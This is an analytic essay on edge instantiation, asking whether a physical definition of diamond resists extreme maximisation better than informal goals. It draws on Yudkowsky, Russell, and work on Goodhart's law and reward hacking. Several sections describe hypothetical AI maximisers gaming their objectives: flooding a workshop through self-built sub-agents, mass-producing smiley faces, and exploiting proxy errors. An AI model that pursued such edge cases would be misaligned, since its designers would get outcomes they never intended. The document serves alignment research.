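# Do physically grounded goal definitions resist edge instantiation better than informal ones?

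## What are edge instantiation and a physically grounded definition?

Edge instantiation is the tendency for the highest-scoring solution to a stated goal to be an extreme case that whoever set the goal would not accept as what they meant. The idea belongs to AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. In *Edge instantiation*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) hypothesised that, for most goals people might formalise or teach to capable machines, the best-scoring outcome will strike those people as a very unnatural instance of what they asked for, or as no instance at all.

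One suggested defence is to define the goal in physical terms, and diamond is the usual test case. Jewellery buyers recognise a diamond by a loose set of features, but a chemist can define it by counting carbon atoms that are covalently bonded to (share electrons with) exactly four other carbon atoms. Counting atoms seems to leave less room for odd cases, but it may just move them into physical conditions that nobody had in mind.

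### Goals as scoring rules

Alignment researchers usually treat a goal as a scoring rule, or utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number. A maximiser is an agent or search process that picks whatever option scores highest. *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, a talk published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on alignment, describes the parts of such an agent. The designer writes the scoring rule, a prediction program estimates the expected score of each available action, and a search program outputs an action with a high expected score. In symbols, the agent looks for the action a that maximises E[U | a], the expected value of the score U if the agent takes action a. A real agent cannot check every action, so it picks the best one it can find with the time and computing power it has.

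The designer's intended target affects the outcome only as far as the score captures it. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) makes the same point about machine learning, where the objective function is a proxy for the true objective and the model cannot distinguish the two.

### The smiling faces

The best-known example of edge instantiation came from a real proposal. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Bill Hibbard (2001) wanted very capable machines to love people. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what they had learned into more complex machines as their basic values, so that human happiness reinforced whatever behaviour produced it. Hibbard anticipated one kind of extreme, warning against reducing the values to a single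 number such as average human happiness, because that might reward a machine for causing the deaths of unhappy people.

In a 2006 draft chapter, Yudkowsky asked whether a recogniser for smiling human faces would class a tiny picture of a smiley face with a smiling human, and whether a superintelligent machine built on it would tile the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called the assumptions contradictory because the machine would have to be clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human one. In a 2006 email headed *Re: Two draft papers*, he added that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, hard-wired recognition would be more accurate than human recognition.

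Yudkowsky answered in the essay *Magical Categories* that telling two pictures apart differs from sorting them as somebody intended. Any two images with different pixels are easy to tell apart, but training photographs of smiles, frowns, cats and boats don't determine whether a molecular smiley face counts as a smile. There are 2^65536 possible black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels, and 2^(2^65536) ways to divide them into smiles and non-smiles, so any practical training set is consistent with a vast number of divisions.

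Hibbard could fairly say that better training would rule out silly recognition mistakes. Yudkowsky also described a case that involves no such mistake. Even if the machine's concept of a smile matched Hibbard's on every human face, a powerful enough machine could wire real faces into permanent smiles and manufacture copies of them. The example simplifies Hibbard's full proposal, which included voices and body language and would take more than a fixed grin to satisfy. But it shows that a machine can classify every case correctly and still produce something horrible. Hibbard had by then revised the scheme so that people's agreement would keep correcting the machine's idea of happiness. Yudkowsky similarly objected that the machine would mass-produce whatever its concepts counted as a programmer who agrees.

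### Variables that nobody constrained

Yudkowsky's explanation of why the faces would be tiny rests on an observation by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), Russell noted that when an objective depends on only k of n variables, a system that optimises it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, and that the result may be highly undesirable if people care about one of them. The goal of making as many smiles as possible depends on their number, not their size. A given amount of matter yields more smiles if each is smaller, so a system maximising their number would make each one as small as possible.

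A maximiser systematically misses the ordinary cases of a word like "smile", because they tend to lie in the middle of the range and the highest score tends to lie at an end. Ambiguity alone would not cause this. A machine that picked at random among the things the word covers might surprise its owner only occasionally. Removing the ambiguity may not help either, because a definition could fix the exact curvature of a smile and still leave its width free.

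Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a formal version of Russell's observation. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, but the machine's objective includes only J of them, where J < L. All the attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a minimum value. If the machine's optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. Otherwise, the machine could slightly lower an omitted attribute that was above its minimum, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

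Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content recommendation system. The designer cares about the sum of four attributes, which are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Limited resources mean that the squares of the four can't sum to more than 100. If the objective includes all four, the best state puts each at 5, for a total of 20. If it includes only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can go below zero, those two rise to about 7.1 each, diversity and well-being fall to zero, and the total is about 14. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that an attribute at its floor is not necessarily a disaster. The harm depends largely on how low the floor is, and their second theorem gives the conditions under which a low enough floor makes the final state arbitrarily bad.

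Not everyone accepts Russell's observation as a general rule. The essay *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* says that it probably holds when maximising a variable pushes it to values that would not arise naturally, but that this is less obvious when the variables need only take plausible values. *AGI is likely to be cautious* contains the broader objection that extremes are likely only if the agent knows its environment perfectly, which no real agent does. The first objection is a sound limit on Russell's claim, which concerns objectives that reward ever more of something. The second seems weaker, since uncertainty about the environment can itself be a reason to take extreme measures.

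### The cauldron

In the Disney film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the workshop. Yudkowsky uses the story to show what happens when a designer repairs a goal one fault at a time. In the simplest version, the score rises with the amount of water, so 4,000 buckets score higher than four. The designer therefore forbids the agent to move more than 50 kilograms of material in total. The agent uses its 50 kilograms to build other agents, which build still more agents that flood the workshop. The limit ruled out one extreme option, but the highest-scoring option left was also extreme, and carrying four buckets and then stopping still scored lower.

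Capping the score looks more promising, but it still gives the agent a reason to keep adding water. Suppose the goal is worth 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise, so that extra water adds nothing to the score. The agent still maximises its *expected* score, which in this case is just the probability of success. That probability never quite reaches 1, because the cauldron might have a leak or one of the agents might break down. If more agents and more water raise it from 99.9% to 99.99%, the agent will choose the plan that uses more of them, since the score includes no penalty for doing so. MIRI's *AI Alignment* (2016), the transcript of a lecture that Yudkowsky gave at Stanford, extends the example to an agent with galactic technology that dumps enormous volumes of water on one cauldron. Defining "four buckets" more precisely, as a number of litres, would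 not fix the problem.

Making the agent less ambitious only partly helps. An agent that accepts any plan with an expected score of at least 0.999 may stop at four buckets, but a plan that causes a flood also meets that threshold. A stage inside the agent may propose flooding if it ranks plans by another measure, such as how little disk space the planning takes.

The Stanford lecture also considers penalizing the agent for its impact, measured by how many elements of its world-model an action disturbs. The penalty appears to work until the agent learns Newton's law of gravitation. Every action then counts as disturbing everything within reach of its gravity. Moving a hand on Earth, for example, accelerates the Moon by roughly 10^-30 metres per second squared. All actions therefore receive the same penalty, which no longer discourages any of them.

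These machines are imagined, and in the argument they have plentiful resources and a score that doesn't penalize using them. A broom with two buckets and no way to make more brooms would do little harm.

### Two definitions of diamond

An informal definition is an ordinary-language word or description that a person or machine has to apply by judgement, such as "a very hard, clear, brilliant gemstone" for diamond. A physically grounded definition uses the quantities and structures of physics or chemistry, such as atoms, bonds, energies and times. The diamond maximiser is a hypothetical agent whose only goal is to create as much diamond as physically possible. *Diamond maximizer*, a page on the alignment wiki Arbital, measures the amount of diamond by the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms.

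The definitions give the same result for most engagement rings but differ on other objects. A black industrial diamond isn't a gemstone, but it meets the physical definition because its atoms have the right bonds. A good glass imitation might fool someone who judges by appearance, but counting bonds would rule it out. Size, shape and beauty matter to a jeweller's customer but aren't part of the physical definition.

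### Four ways a definition can fail

Over-inclusion happens when a definition counts things its author wanted to leave out. In Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, someone wishes for their mother to be out of a burning building, and an explosion that throws her out satisfies the wish.

A definition is vague when it doesn't settle whether some case counts. For example, a sign banning vehicles from a park doesn't settle whether a child can ride an electric scooter there. New technology keeps producing such cases. *Magical Categories* uses the example of life support, where no collection of living and dead people from ancient Greece would settle how to classify a patient who still breathes after losing much of her brain. Scientific terms can be vague too. "Carbon" didn't settle whether carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than carbon-12, counted as carbon until somebody decided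 whether the number of neutrons mattered.

Loss of reference occurs when a new theory replaces the one a definition was written in, and the definition no longer picks out anything. A sixteenth-century physician might have left an assistant a note to restore the balance of a patient's humours. A modern nurse who found the note could not carry it out, because there are no humours to balance. The article *Ontology identification* raises the same worry about an agent whose idea of diamond requires carbon atoms with no smaller parts.

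Model error is a mistake in the simulator or theory that produces the score, rather than in the definition. For example, a driver asks for the quickest route, which is what she wants, but the satnav's map is out of date and it directs her to a bridge that closed last month. Maximisers are especially prone to this error because they choose the action with the highest predicted score, which favours actions whose scores the model overstates.

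In physics, an effective theory is accurate over a limited range of scales without describing what happens at smaller ones. For example, an engineer can design a wing by treating air as a smooth fluid, without considering molecules. The domain of validity of a theory or definition is the range of conditions, such as energies, pressures and sizes, within which it is known to work. The smooth-fluid theory is outside its domain at altitudes where the air is so thin that molecules seldom collide. *Ontology identification* suggests that a realistic diamond maximiser would switch between such descriptions, reasoning about wings in aerodynamics, atoms in chemistry and nuclei in nuclear engineering. The term "covalently bonded" belongs to the chemical level.

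Defenders of the physical definition hold that defining diamond by its atoms and bonds settles whether any arrangement of matter counts as diamond, so a maximiser has no loose wording to exploit and its best outcome is a very large amount of diamond. Critics hold that the definition constrains only the quantities its author thought to write down, so a powerful enough search will push all the others to whatever extremes raise the diamond count, in physical conditions the author never considered.

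## Why expect a physical definition to leave fewer edges?

Much of the case for the physical definition comes from Yudkowsky, who also warned about edge instantiation. He reasons that if someone could define exactly what a diamond is, then "in theory" an agent that maximised diamond should avoid edge instantiation. It should also avoid unforeseen maximums, which are top-scoring options the designer never thought of.

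His reasoning rests on simplicity. A score goes wrong at the extremes because it leaves out things people care about. If a designer could write down everything they cared about in a very short formula, the highest-scoring outcome would be the best one. Human values seem far too complicated for that, but diamond is a repeating arrangement of one element, so it looks much easier to specify than happiness or most other things somebody might ask a machine to produce.

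Tegmark (2014), in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, gave a different reason, based on how long a goal keeps its meaning. He imagined a machine programmed to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. It starts by encouraging compassion and church attendance, but its goal becomes meaningless once it completely understands humans scientifically and finds that there are no souls. Tegmark thought that words like "good" and "meaningful" might also lose their meaning, because they describe preferences that evolution happened to give humans. He concluded that, of the goals anyone can currently program, only those stated purely in physical quantities, such as energy or the arrangement of particles, are guaranteed to stay well-defined as the machine becomes more intelligent. A change in physics itself might break that guarantee.

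### Exactness and match

This case mixes two claims. One is that the definition is exact, so it determines how much any arrangement of matter counts toward the goal. The other is that the definition matches what its author intended, so whatever counts is something the author wanted.

Tegmark's guarantee concerns only exactness. Counting all carbon atoms would be just as exact as counting only those with four carbon neighbours, but a block of graphite would score as well as a diamond of the same weight. A definition can also match the intended goal well without being exact. A jeweller asked to find "whatever you would call a diamond" may serve her customer perfectly, even if she couldn't say in advance how she would classify every possible stone.

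Exactness removes vagueness, but edge instantiation can still occur if the definition differs from what people mean. Yudkowsky's statement of the diamond problem allows for this. He leaves others to define "bonded" precisely and accepts any crisp definition, provided that people are confident that maximizing it would produce something they'd intuitively see as diamond. Crispness can't provide that confidence, so the argument depends mostly on this condition.

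### A goal that nobody needs

Tegmark himself doubted that physical goals would help, because he knew of no final goal that was both definable and desirable. Entropy, roughly a measure of disorder, is definable, but without gravity, maximising it leads to a uniform universe in which nothing changes. He considered several other quantities that seemed definable, including the total amount of consciousness, but maximising that might favour ten billion people in unbearable suffering over nine billion happy ones. He added that humans don't seem to be the optimal solution to any well-defined physics problem, so a superintelligent machine with a physically defined goal could probably do better by eliminating them.

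Defenders of the diamond example can reply that nobody proposed it as a good goal for a real machine. In the example, the person setting the goal wants as much diamond as possible and nothing else. For that person, turning the Earth into diamond is a success, however bad it is for everyone living there. If an agent still produced something other than diamond, the complexity of human values could not explain the failure.

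That reply is fair, and it makes diamond a usable test of whether exactness prevents edge instantiation. But it also limits what a success would show. A factory owner who wants industrial diamonds also wants the factory and its workers to survive, and a count of carbon atoms measures neither.

### A limit on the loss

A short piece of algebra shows what kind of accuracy would protect the author. Suppose each option x has a true value V(x) for the author, and the definition gives it the score S(x) = V(x) + E(x), where E(x) is the error. Suppose also that the error is never larger than e in either direction. If a is the option with the highest score and b is the option with the highest true value, then:

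V(a) ≥ S(a) − e ≥ S(b) − e

S(b) − e ≥ V(b) − 2e

The first step uses the limit on the error at a, the second uses the fact that a has the highest score, and the third uses the limit on the error at b. The maximiser's choice therefore falls short of the best option by at most 2e. This holds however many options the agent considers. It also holds for expected scores, because the average of errors no larger than e is also no larger than e.

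The limit depends on the largest error, so a definition that is nearly always right may have no useful guarantee. For example, suppose a million possible designs have true values spread evenly from 0 to 10. A "spiked" definition scores every design at its true value except one worthless design, which it scores at 100. A "blurred" definition is wrong almost everywhere, with errors spread evenly between −2 and 2.

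| | Spiked definition | Blurred definition |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of the error | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Largest error | 100 | 2 |
| Lowest true value a maximiser could end up with | 0 | 6 |

The spiked definition is 10,000 times more accurate on average, but a maximiser that uses it always picks the worthless design. With the blurred definition, the worst case is that the best design, worth 10, and a design worth 6 both score 8. The maximiser might then choose the design worth 6, but nothing worse.

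Capping scores at 10 wouldn't fix the spiked definition, because the worthless design would then tie with the best one. A weaker search would help much more. An agent that checked 1,000 random designs would have a one in 1,000 chance of finding the worthless one, and would otherwise usually choose a design worth about 9.99. With a million random designs, the chance rises to about 63%, and an agent that checks every design is certain to find the worthless one.

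Keeping the largest error small is enough for safety but isn't strictly necessary. If the worthless design scored 9, the maximiser would not choose it, despite the large error. Overstatement and understatement also matter differently, because the proof uses only how much the score overstates the option the agent chooses and how much it understates the best option. A definition can fail to count many real diamonds with little harm if it scores the best outcome about right, but it can't safely overcount anything the agent can make.

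### Omitted features

The largest error can easily become very large when a score leaves something out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the exact conditions under which a low enough minimum value for an omitted attribute makes the outcome arbitrarily bad, whichever incomplete objective the designer chose.

The condition is that the possible states that reach any given level of satisfaction form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, a world pushed too far in any direction must become either impossible or unacceptable. Diminishing returns typically cause this. Each further gain in advertising revenue, for example, might be worth less to the company relative to the resources it uses, until it no longer makes up for what the users lose. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume that people always prefer more of each attribute.

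This theorem applies to the factory owner but not to the imagined author who wants only diamond, because that author has no second attribute to omit. The theorem also assumes that the objective correctly measures the attributes it includes, so it can't show whether counting four-bonded carbon atoms is a good measure of diamond.

### Proxies that put options in the wrong order

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) studies whether an imperfect definition can still be completely safe to maximise. It considers agents that follow policies, meaning rules for choosing actions. The paper calls a proxy hackable if the proxy ranks one policy above another while the true goal ranks them in the opposite order. With an unhackable proxy, raising the score can never lower the true value.

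Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to the owner. A reward for cleaning only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, but a reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable, because the robot would rank cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. Small inaccuracies can also be harmless. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, the robot can safely treat them as equal. But if the kitchen is worth 3, treating them as equal would make the robot prefer cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, to cleaning the kitchen.

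Such lucky cases disappear when the agent can vary its behaviour smoothly. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the available policies include an open set, meaning a region in which the agent can adjust its action probabilities slightly in every direction, any unhackable proxy must rank all the policies exactly as the true goal does. The only exceptions are when the proxy or the true goal treats every policy as equally good. Considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't help, since they also include an open set. The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action.

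For a finite list of policies, Skalse and colleagues proved that imperfect but unhackable proxies exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) slightly corrects this theorem by adding a condition that rules out a degenerate case. It also extends the analysis to agents whose goal is right but whose model of the world is wrong. If the agent can vary its policy freely, then, apart from trivial cases, any model that ranks the policies differently from reality will put at least one pair in the wrong order. A faulty physics simulator could therefore mislead an agent that uses it to score plans, even if the agent's definition of diamond is perfect.

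These results are less damaging to the physical definition than they sound, because a definition counts as hackable if it puts even one pair of options in the wrong order, however small the difference in their true value. The blurred definition is hackable, but its author can never lose more than 4 points out of 10 by using it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their standard is arguably too strict, and that a hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to hacking. They suggest a looser version that ignores mistakes below some size. The 2e limit satisfies such a version, because the same algebra shows that when one option scores higher than another, its true value can be at most 2e lower.

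*Correlated Proxies* (2024) also rejects the strict standard as too restrictive, and cites earlier research on proxies whose error never exceeds a constant, which is the assumption behind the 2e limit. It is reasonable to want such a bound from a definition of diamond, but stating the definition in terms of atoms does not by itself guarantee one.

### Rare but enormous errors

If the error has no known limit, its distribution matters. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) also treats the score as true value plus error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In one of the paper's models, optimisation means choosing at random among the options that score above a threshold, and stronger optimisation means a higher threshold.

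The outcome depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Human heights are light-tailed, since nobody is ten times as tall as average, but wealth is heavy-tailed. Suppose the error is heavy-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail. As the threshold rises, the expected true value of the chosen option falls back to the average for all options, because an enormous score most likely comes from an ordinary option with an enormous error.

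If the error is independent of the true value and has a thin enough tail, and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value instead rises without limit. Heavy tails can also defeat the common safeguard of penalising a model for drifting from its original version during training. Kwa and colleagues proved that some policies reach an arbitrarily high score with almost no drift or real improvement.

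Light-tailed errors aren't enough if they depend on the true value, as another of their examples shows. True values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score is exactly right except for options with true values between −1 and 1, where the error follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The error therefore averages zero at every true value and is never heavy-tailed. But as the threshold rises, the expected true value of the chosen option goes to 0, because mediocre options with large errors far outnumber the best options above the threshold, even though the best options are scored correctly.

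Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) extended this work in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* by dropping the assumption that the true value and the error are independent. If the two jointly follow a bell-shaped distribution and the true value varies more than the error, optimising the score keeps raising the true value even when they are correlated. For example, if they are uncorrelated, with a variance of 4 for the true value and 1 for the error, raising an already high score threshold by one point raises the expected true value by about 0.8 points.

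They also constructed a case in which optimisation does harm. The error is heavy-tailed, and large errors tend to occur where the true value is low. As the threshold rises, the expected true value falls to zero, its minimum. In one version, doubling a high threshold cuts the expected true value to about a quarter. The fall is faster when the error's tail is lighter, so the weight of the tail alone doesn't determine the damage. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the broader pattern, in which optimisation remains useful if the true value has the heavier tail, but becomes useless and then harmful as the error's tail grows relatively heavier.

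A physical definition could plausibly have the worse kind of error. It might be exactly right about every stone in a jeweller's shop but wildly wrong about a few structures that nobody has ever made, while an informal judge might make frequent small mistakes but never a huge one. Neither pattern is guaranteed, and a judge trained on examples can also fail badly on something unlike its training examples.

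Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models, programs trained to predict how people would rate text. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. But they suspected that the errors depended on the true value, so this result doesn't show that maximising the scores is safe.

### Longer searches

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analysed a common method in which a language model writes N answers to a question and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. They assumed that the reward model's typical error was small, as measured by its mean squared error on the language model's answers.

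A larger N makes a good answer more likely to be among the candidates, but it also gives the reward model more chances to overrate a bad one. Huang and colleagues showed that, up to constants and logarithmic factors, the shortfall is at most C/N + ε√N, where ε is the square root of the mean squared error and C depends on how readily the language model produces good answers. They also proved that for any N, there are cases in which the shortfall really is about ε√N, so quadrupling the number of candidates can double the worst-case shortfall. In one of their experiments, on school mathematics problems, accuracy rose at first and then fell as N increased.

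Their remedy is a different selection method that limits how strongly it favours answers the language model would rarely write. Its guarantee doesn't get worse as N grows. A similar limit might protect a diamond maximiser by keeping it close to familiar ways of making diamond, but that protection would come from restricting the search rather than from the definition.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reached a more favourable conclusion using a different measure. They judged the reward model by how often it ranks two typical answers correctly, and the result by how often the chosen answer beats a typical one. By these measures, picking the best of N answers is optimal if N is well chosen. Reward hacking can still occur when N is large, and even a reward model that almost always ranks pairs correctly can cause a large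 loss of true value. For example, the spiked definition misorders only about two random pairs in a million, but all of them include the worthless design.

### The advantage of a simple goal

Some formal work supports the idea that a simple goal is safer. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) asked how much information about the true goal a score must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximise it. They proved a lower bound, in bits, that is the product of two factors. The first grows with the amount of information needed to identify one safe outcome. The second is 1/p, where p is the average chance that a capable agent could bring about the outcome for which that chance is highest. If p is tiny, the designer must in effect identify a great many safe outcomes, because most will be unreachable.

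Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for an agent that maintains a company's software, specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and the designer might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. They also prove that a score containing very little information can still be useful if the agent's optimisation is weak enough.

The theorem assumes that the values of outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about the rest. A second version lets similar outcomes share a value but keeps the groups independent of one another. Independence fails completely for someone who wants only diamond, because one short rule determines the value of every outcome. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a short, safe definition of diamond. This is probably the best formal support for Yudkowsky's argument from simplicity, but it helps only if the short rule the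 designer writes down matches the intended one.

### What the diamond count must satisfy

For a goal that counts atoms, it makes more sense to measure the error as a share of the total, since a fixed number of miscounted atoms would hardly matter in a planet-sized diamond. Suppose the count is always within 1% of the true amount of diamond. Then, by the same reasoning, the maximiser produces at least 0.99/1.01, or about 98%, of the most diamond it could have made.

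This version of the guarantee requires that anything containing no diamond score zero, because any positive score would exceed the true amount by more than 1%. Suppose that some other material also meets the definition, and that the agent can make two tonnes of it with the resources needed for one tonne of diamond. If both contain the same number of qualifying atoms per tonne, the agent will make the other material and no diamond. One mistaken category is enough to cause this, because the agent can mass-produce whatever falls into it. The mistake would be harmless only if the material took more resources per qualifying atom than diamond does.

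The favourable case therefore has to show that the worst error is small across everything the agent could build. Checking the definition against known stones can't show this, because a million correct classifications would establish only that the typical error is small, which is also true of the spiked definition. The physical definition does have one practical advantage over a trained judge. It consists of a few explicit clauses, and people can work out what each would let in, including structures nobody has made.

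## What would an agent build if it maximised carbon atoms bonded to four others?

An agent that followed Yudkowsky's definition exactly and could rearrange whole planets would probably build a vast number of cold, flawless diamond balls, each about 45 kilometres across, and keep them far apart. Most of this design comes from the definition's clause about time, and very little from the word "diamond".

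### The clauses

The definition on the Arbital page starts with the carbon atom. It counts any nucleus that has six protons and is held together by the strong force, whatever the number of neutrons, so it includes every isotope of carbon. It excludes silicon, which forms crystals with the same structure as diamond but has fourteen protons.

A carbon atom counts toward the amount of diamond if it has covalent bonds to exactly four other carbon atoms. The carbon atom in methane doesn't count because its four bonds are all to hydrogen, and those in silicon carbide don't count because each has four silicon neighbours. Some carbon atoms in real diamonds don't count either. In blue diamonds, boron atoms replace some of the carbon atoms, and each boron atom leaves its four neighbours with only three carbon neighbours. A missing atom has the same effect. The agent would therefore have a reason to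 make crystals that are purer and have fewer defects than gem diamonds.

The last clause turns this count into a score by adding up the "Minkowskian interval" that carbon atoms spend bonded to four others over the whole history of the universe. For a single atom, this quantity from Einstein's special relativity equals the time that a clock travelling with the atom would show. Observers moving at different speeds disagree about how long something lasts, but they all agree on what that clock shows, so they all calculate the same score. One atom bonded for two years contributes as much as two atoms bonded for one year each.

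Yudkowsky writes that "any crisp definition will do" if it has "no unforeseen maximum at things we don't intuitively see as diamonds". A definition can meet this condition and still give some credit to things that aren't diamond, as long as the best-scoring outcome is diamond. An early revision also required the physical universe to work roughly as people think it does, but a later one dropped that requirement.

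### Three neighbours instead of four

Early revisions of the page mistakenly counted carbon atoms bonded to exactly *three* others, which describes graphite, the soft grey material in pencils, and graphene, a single sheet of graphite one atom thick. An agent with that goal would have had a reason to destroy diamonds, because a carbon atom inside a diamond is bonded to four others and would not have counted until the agent removed one of those neighbours.

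A reader commented, "Shouldn't this be four?", and someone replied that the page now had the right number. The correction took two revisions. The first fixed the definition of the amount of diamond but left "three" in the definition of the score, so the score rewarded graphite until the second revision.

If the goal had wrongly specified three neighbours instead of four, it would also have allowed a crystal that is mostly theoretical. *Diamond Twin* (Sunada, 2019) describes a structure, proposed by the crystallographer Fritz Laves in 1932, in which every atom has three neighbours and the smallest rings contain ten atoms, compared with six in diamond. Sunada calls it diamond's twin because, apart from its own mirror image, only diamond shares its combination of symmetries. An agent maximising three-bonded carbon would have no reason to prefer it to graphite, which is far easier to make.

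The definition was just as precise when it wrongly said "three", but a reader found the error by checking that one word against school chemistry. A comparable error in a trained diamond recogniser would be much harder to spot because it would be spread across millions of numerical settings.

### What else counts

Some unexpected materials still contain atoms that count under the corrected definition. The last column of the table shows each material's mass per counted atom, in units of roughly the mass of one hydrogen atom.

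| Material | Share of carbon atoms that count | Mass per counted atom |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond, in bulk | All except those at the surface | 12 |
| Lonsdaleite, in bulk | All except those at the surface | 12 |
| BC8 carbon, in bulk | All except those at the surface | 12 |
| Graphite | None | – |
| Adamantane (C10H16) | None | – |
| Cyclohexamantane (C26H30) | 2 in 26 | 171 |
| Neopentane (C5H12) | 1 in 5 | 72 |
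| Polyisobutylene (repeating C4H8) | 1 in 4 | 56 |

Lonsdaleite, or hexagonal diamond, is found in meteorite debris. Each atom bonds to four others, as in ordinary diamond, but the layers stack differently, so the crystal is hexagonal instead of cubic. BC8 is a denser arrangement that physicists long predicted for carbon at extreme pressure. Graphite scores zero because each of its atoms bonds to only three others.

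None of the ten carbon atoms in adamantane would count. They form the smallest cage that could be cut from a diamond crystal, but hydrogen occupies the cut bonds, so four of the atoms have three carbon neighbours and the other six have two. Larger pieces score slightly higher. *Isolation and Structural Proof of the Large Diamond Molecule, Cyclohexamantane (C26H30)* (Dahl, Moldowan and colleagues, 2003) reports the extraction of a 26-carbon cage from petroleum and describes it as a nanometre-sized diamond of about 10^-21 carats. Only the two atoms at the cage's centre have four carbon neighbours.

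Neopentane is a gas at room temperature. Each molecule has five carbon atoms, one of which is bonded to the other four, so one carbon atom in five counts. Polyisobutylene is a rubbery polymer used in sealants and some chewing gum. One of the four carbon atoms in each repeating unit counts, because it is bonded to two carbon atoms along the chain and two at its sides. The other three are bonded to fewer than four carbon atoms.

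The definition therefore excludes some small cage molecules that chemists call diamond, and it counts some of the carbon atoms in the rubber in chewing gum. Excluding the cages does almost no harm, but counting atoms in rubber would matter a great deal if an agent could produce counted atoms with fewer resources by making rubber than by making diamond.

### Why bulk carbon beats rubber

A short proof shows why ordinary chain molecules can't compete. Take a molecule of n carbon atoms with no rings, in which k atoms have four carbon neighbours. A connected structure without rings has exactly n − 1 links between its carbon atoms. Each link has two ends, so the numbers of carbon neighbours add up to 2(n − 1). The k counted atoms account for 4k of that total, and each of the other n − k atoms has at least one neighbour. Therefore:

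2(n − 1) ≥ 4k + (n − k)

k ≤ (n − 2)/3

In a carbon chain without rings, fewer than a third of the carbon atoms can be bonded to four others, however long or branched the chain is. To do better, the agent has to form rings by bonding the atoms at the ends of branches to one another. If it keeps doing this in every direction, it gets a solid network, such as diamond, in which only the surface atoms are bonded to fewer than four others.

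Hydrogen also adds mass without adding to the score. Polyisobutylene needs about 4.7 times as much mass as diamond for each atom that counts, and neopentane needs six times as much. An agent that could fuse hydrogen into heavier elements would score higher by turning that hydrogen into more carbon. The definition therefore satisfies Yudkowsky's proviso for rubber, even though rubber gets some credit.

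This comparison treats matter as the scarce resource. A weaker agent might instead have a cash budget, and industrial diamond costs far more than 4.7 times as much per kilogram as rubber. If its score depended only on how many atoms had four carbon neighbours at the end of the week, it would buy rubber. The weaker agent would then produce the unwanted edge case and the stronger one wouldn't, which is the opposite of what most examples of edge instantiation would suggest. The time clause probably helps, because rubber in ordinary use degrades within decades and diamond lasts for geological ages. But the agent could also make the rubber last longer by keeping it cold and away from oxygen.

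Counting neighbours doesn't distinguish diamond from other four-bonded carbon networks. By 2016, chemists had catalogued around 500 hypothetical three-dimensional carbon crystals, some of them four-bonded throughout. Disordered carbon can also qualify, since the hardest diamond-like coatings consist mostly of four-bonded carbon with no regular crystal pattern. Cubic diamond has the lowest energy of the known four-bonded forms at ordinary pressures, which gives the agent some reason to choose it. That reason comes from physics rather than the goal definition, and it disappears at high enough pressure.

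### Diamond under pressure

Only the atoms at a diamond's surface are bonded to fewer than four others, and a larger diamond has a smaller share of its atoms there. An agent that counted fully bonded atoms at one moment would therefore prefer one enormous ball to many small ones. But in a large enough ball, gravity would compress the centre until the carbon changed structure.

For a ball of uniform density ρ and radius R, the pressure at the centre is (2π/3)Gρ²R², where G is Newton's gravitational constant. Diamond has a density of about 3,500 kilograms per cubic metre, so the central pressure reaches 1 terapascal, or about 10 million atmospheres, at a radius of roughly 24,000 kilometres. Such a ball would have about 34 times the Earth's mass. This estimate ignores compression, which nearly doubles diamond's density at that pressure, so a real ball would reach 1 terapascal with less mass.

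According to calculations, BC8 is more stable than diamond above about 1 terapascal, but diamond is very slow to change. Lazicki, McGonegle and colleagues (2021), in *Metastability of diamond ramp-compressed to 2 TPa*, compressed diamond samples with lasers at the National Ignition Facility in California. They raised the pressure gradually over billionths of a second, because a sudden shock heats diamond enough to melt it. At peak pressure, a second set of lasers struck a metal foil to produce a flash of X-rays, and the pattern of scattered X-rays showed how the atoms were arranged.

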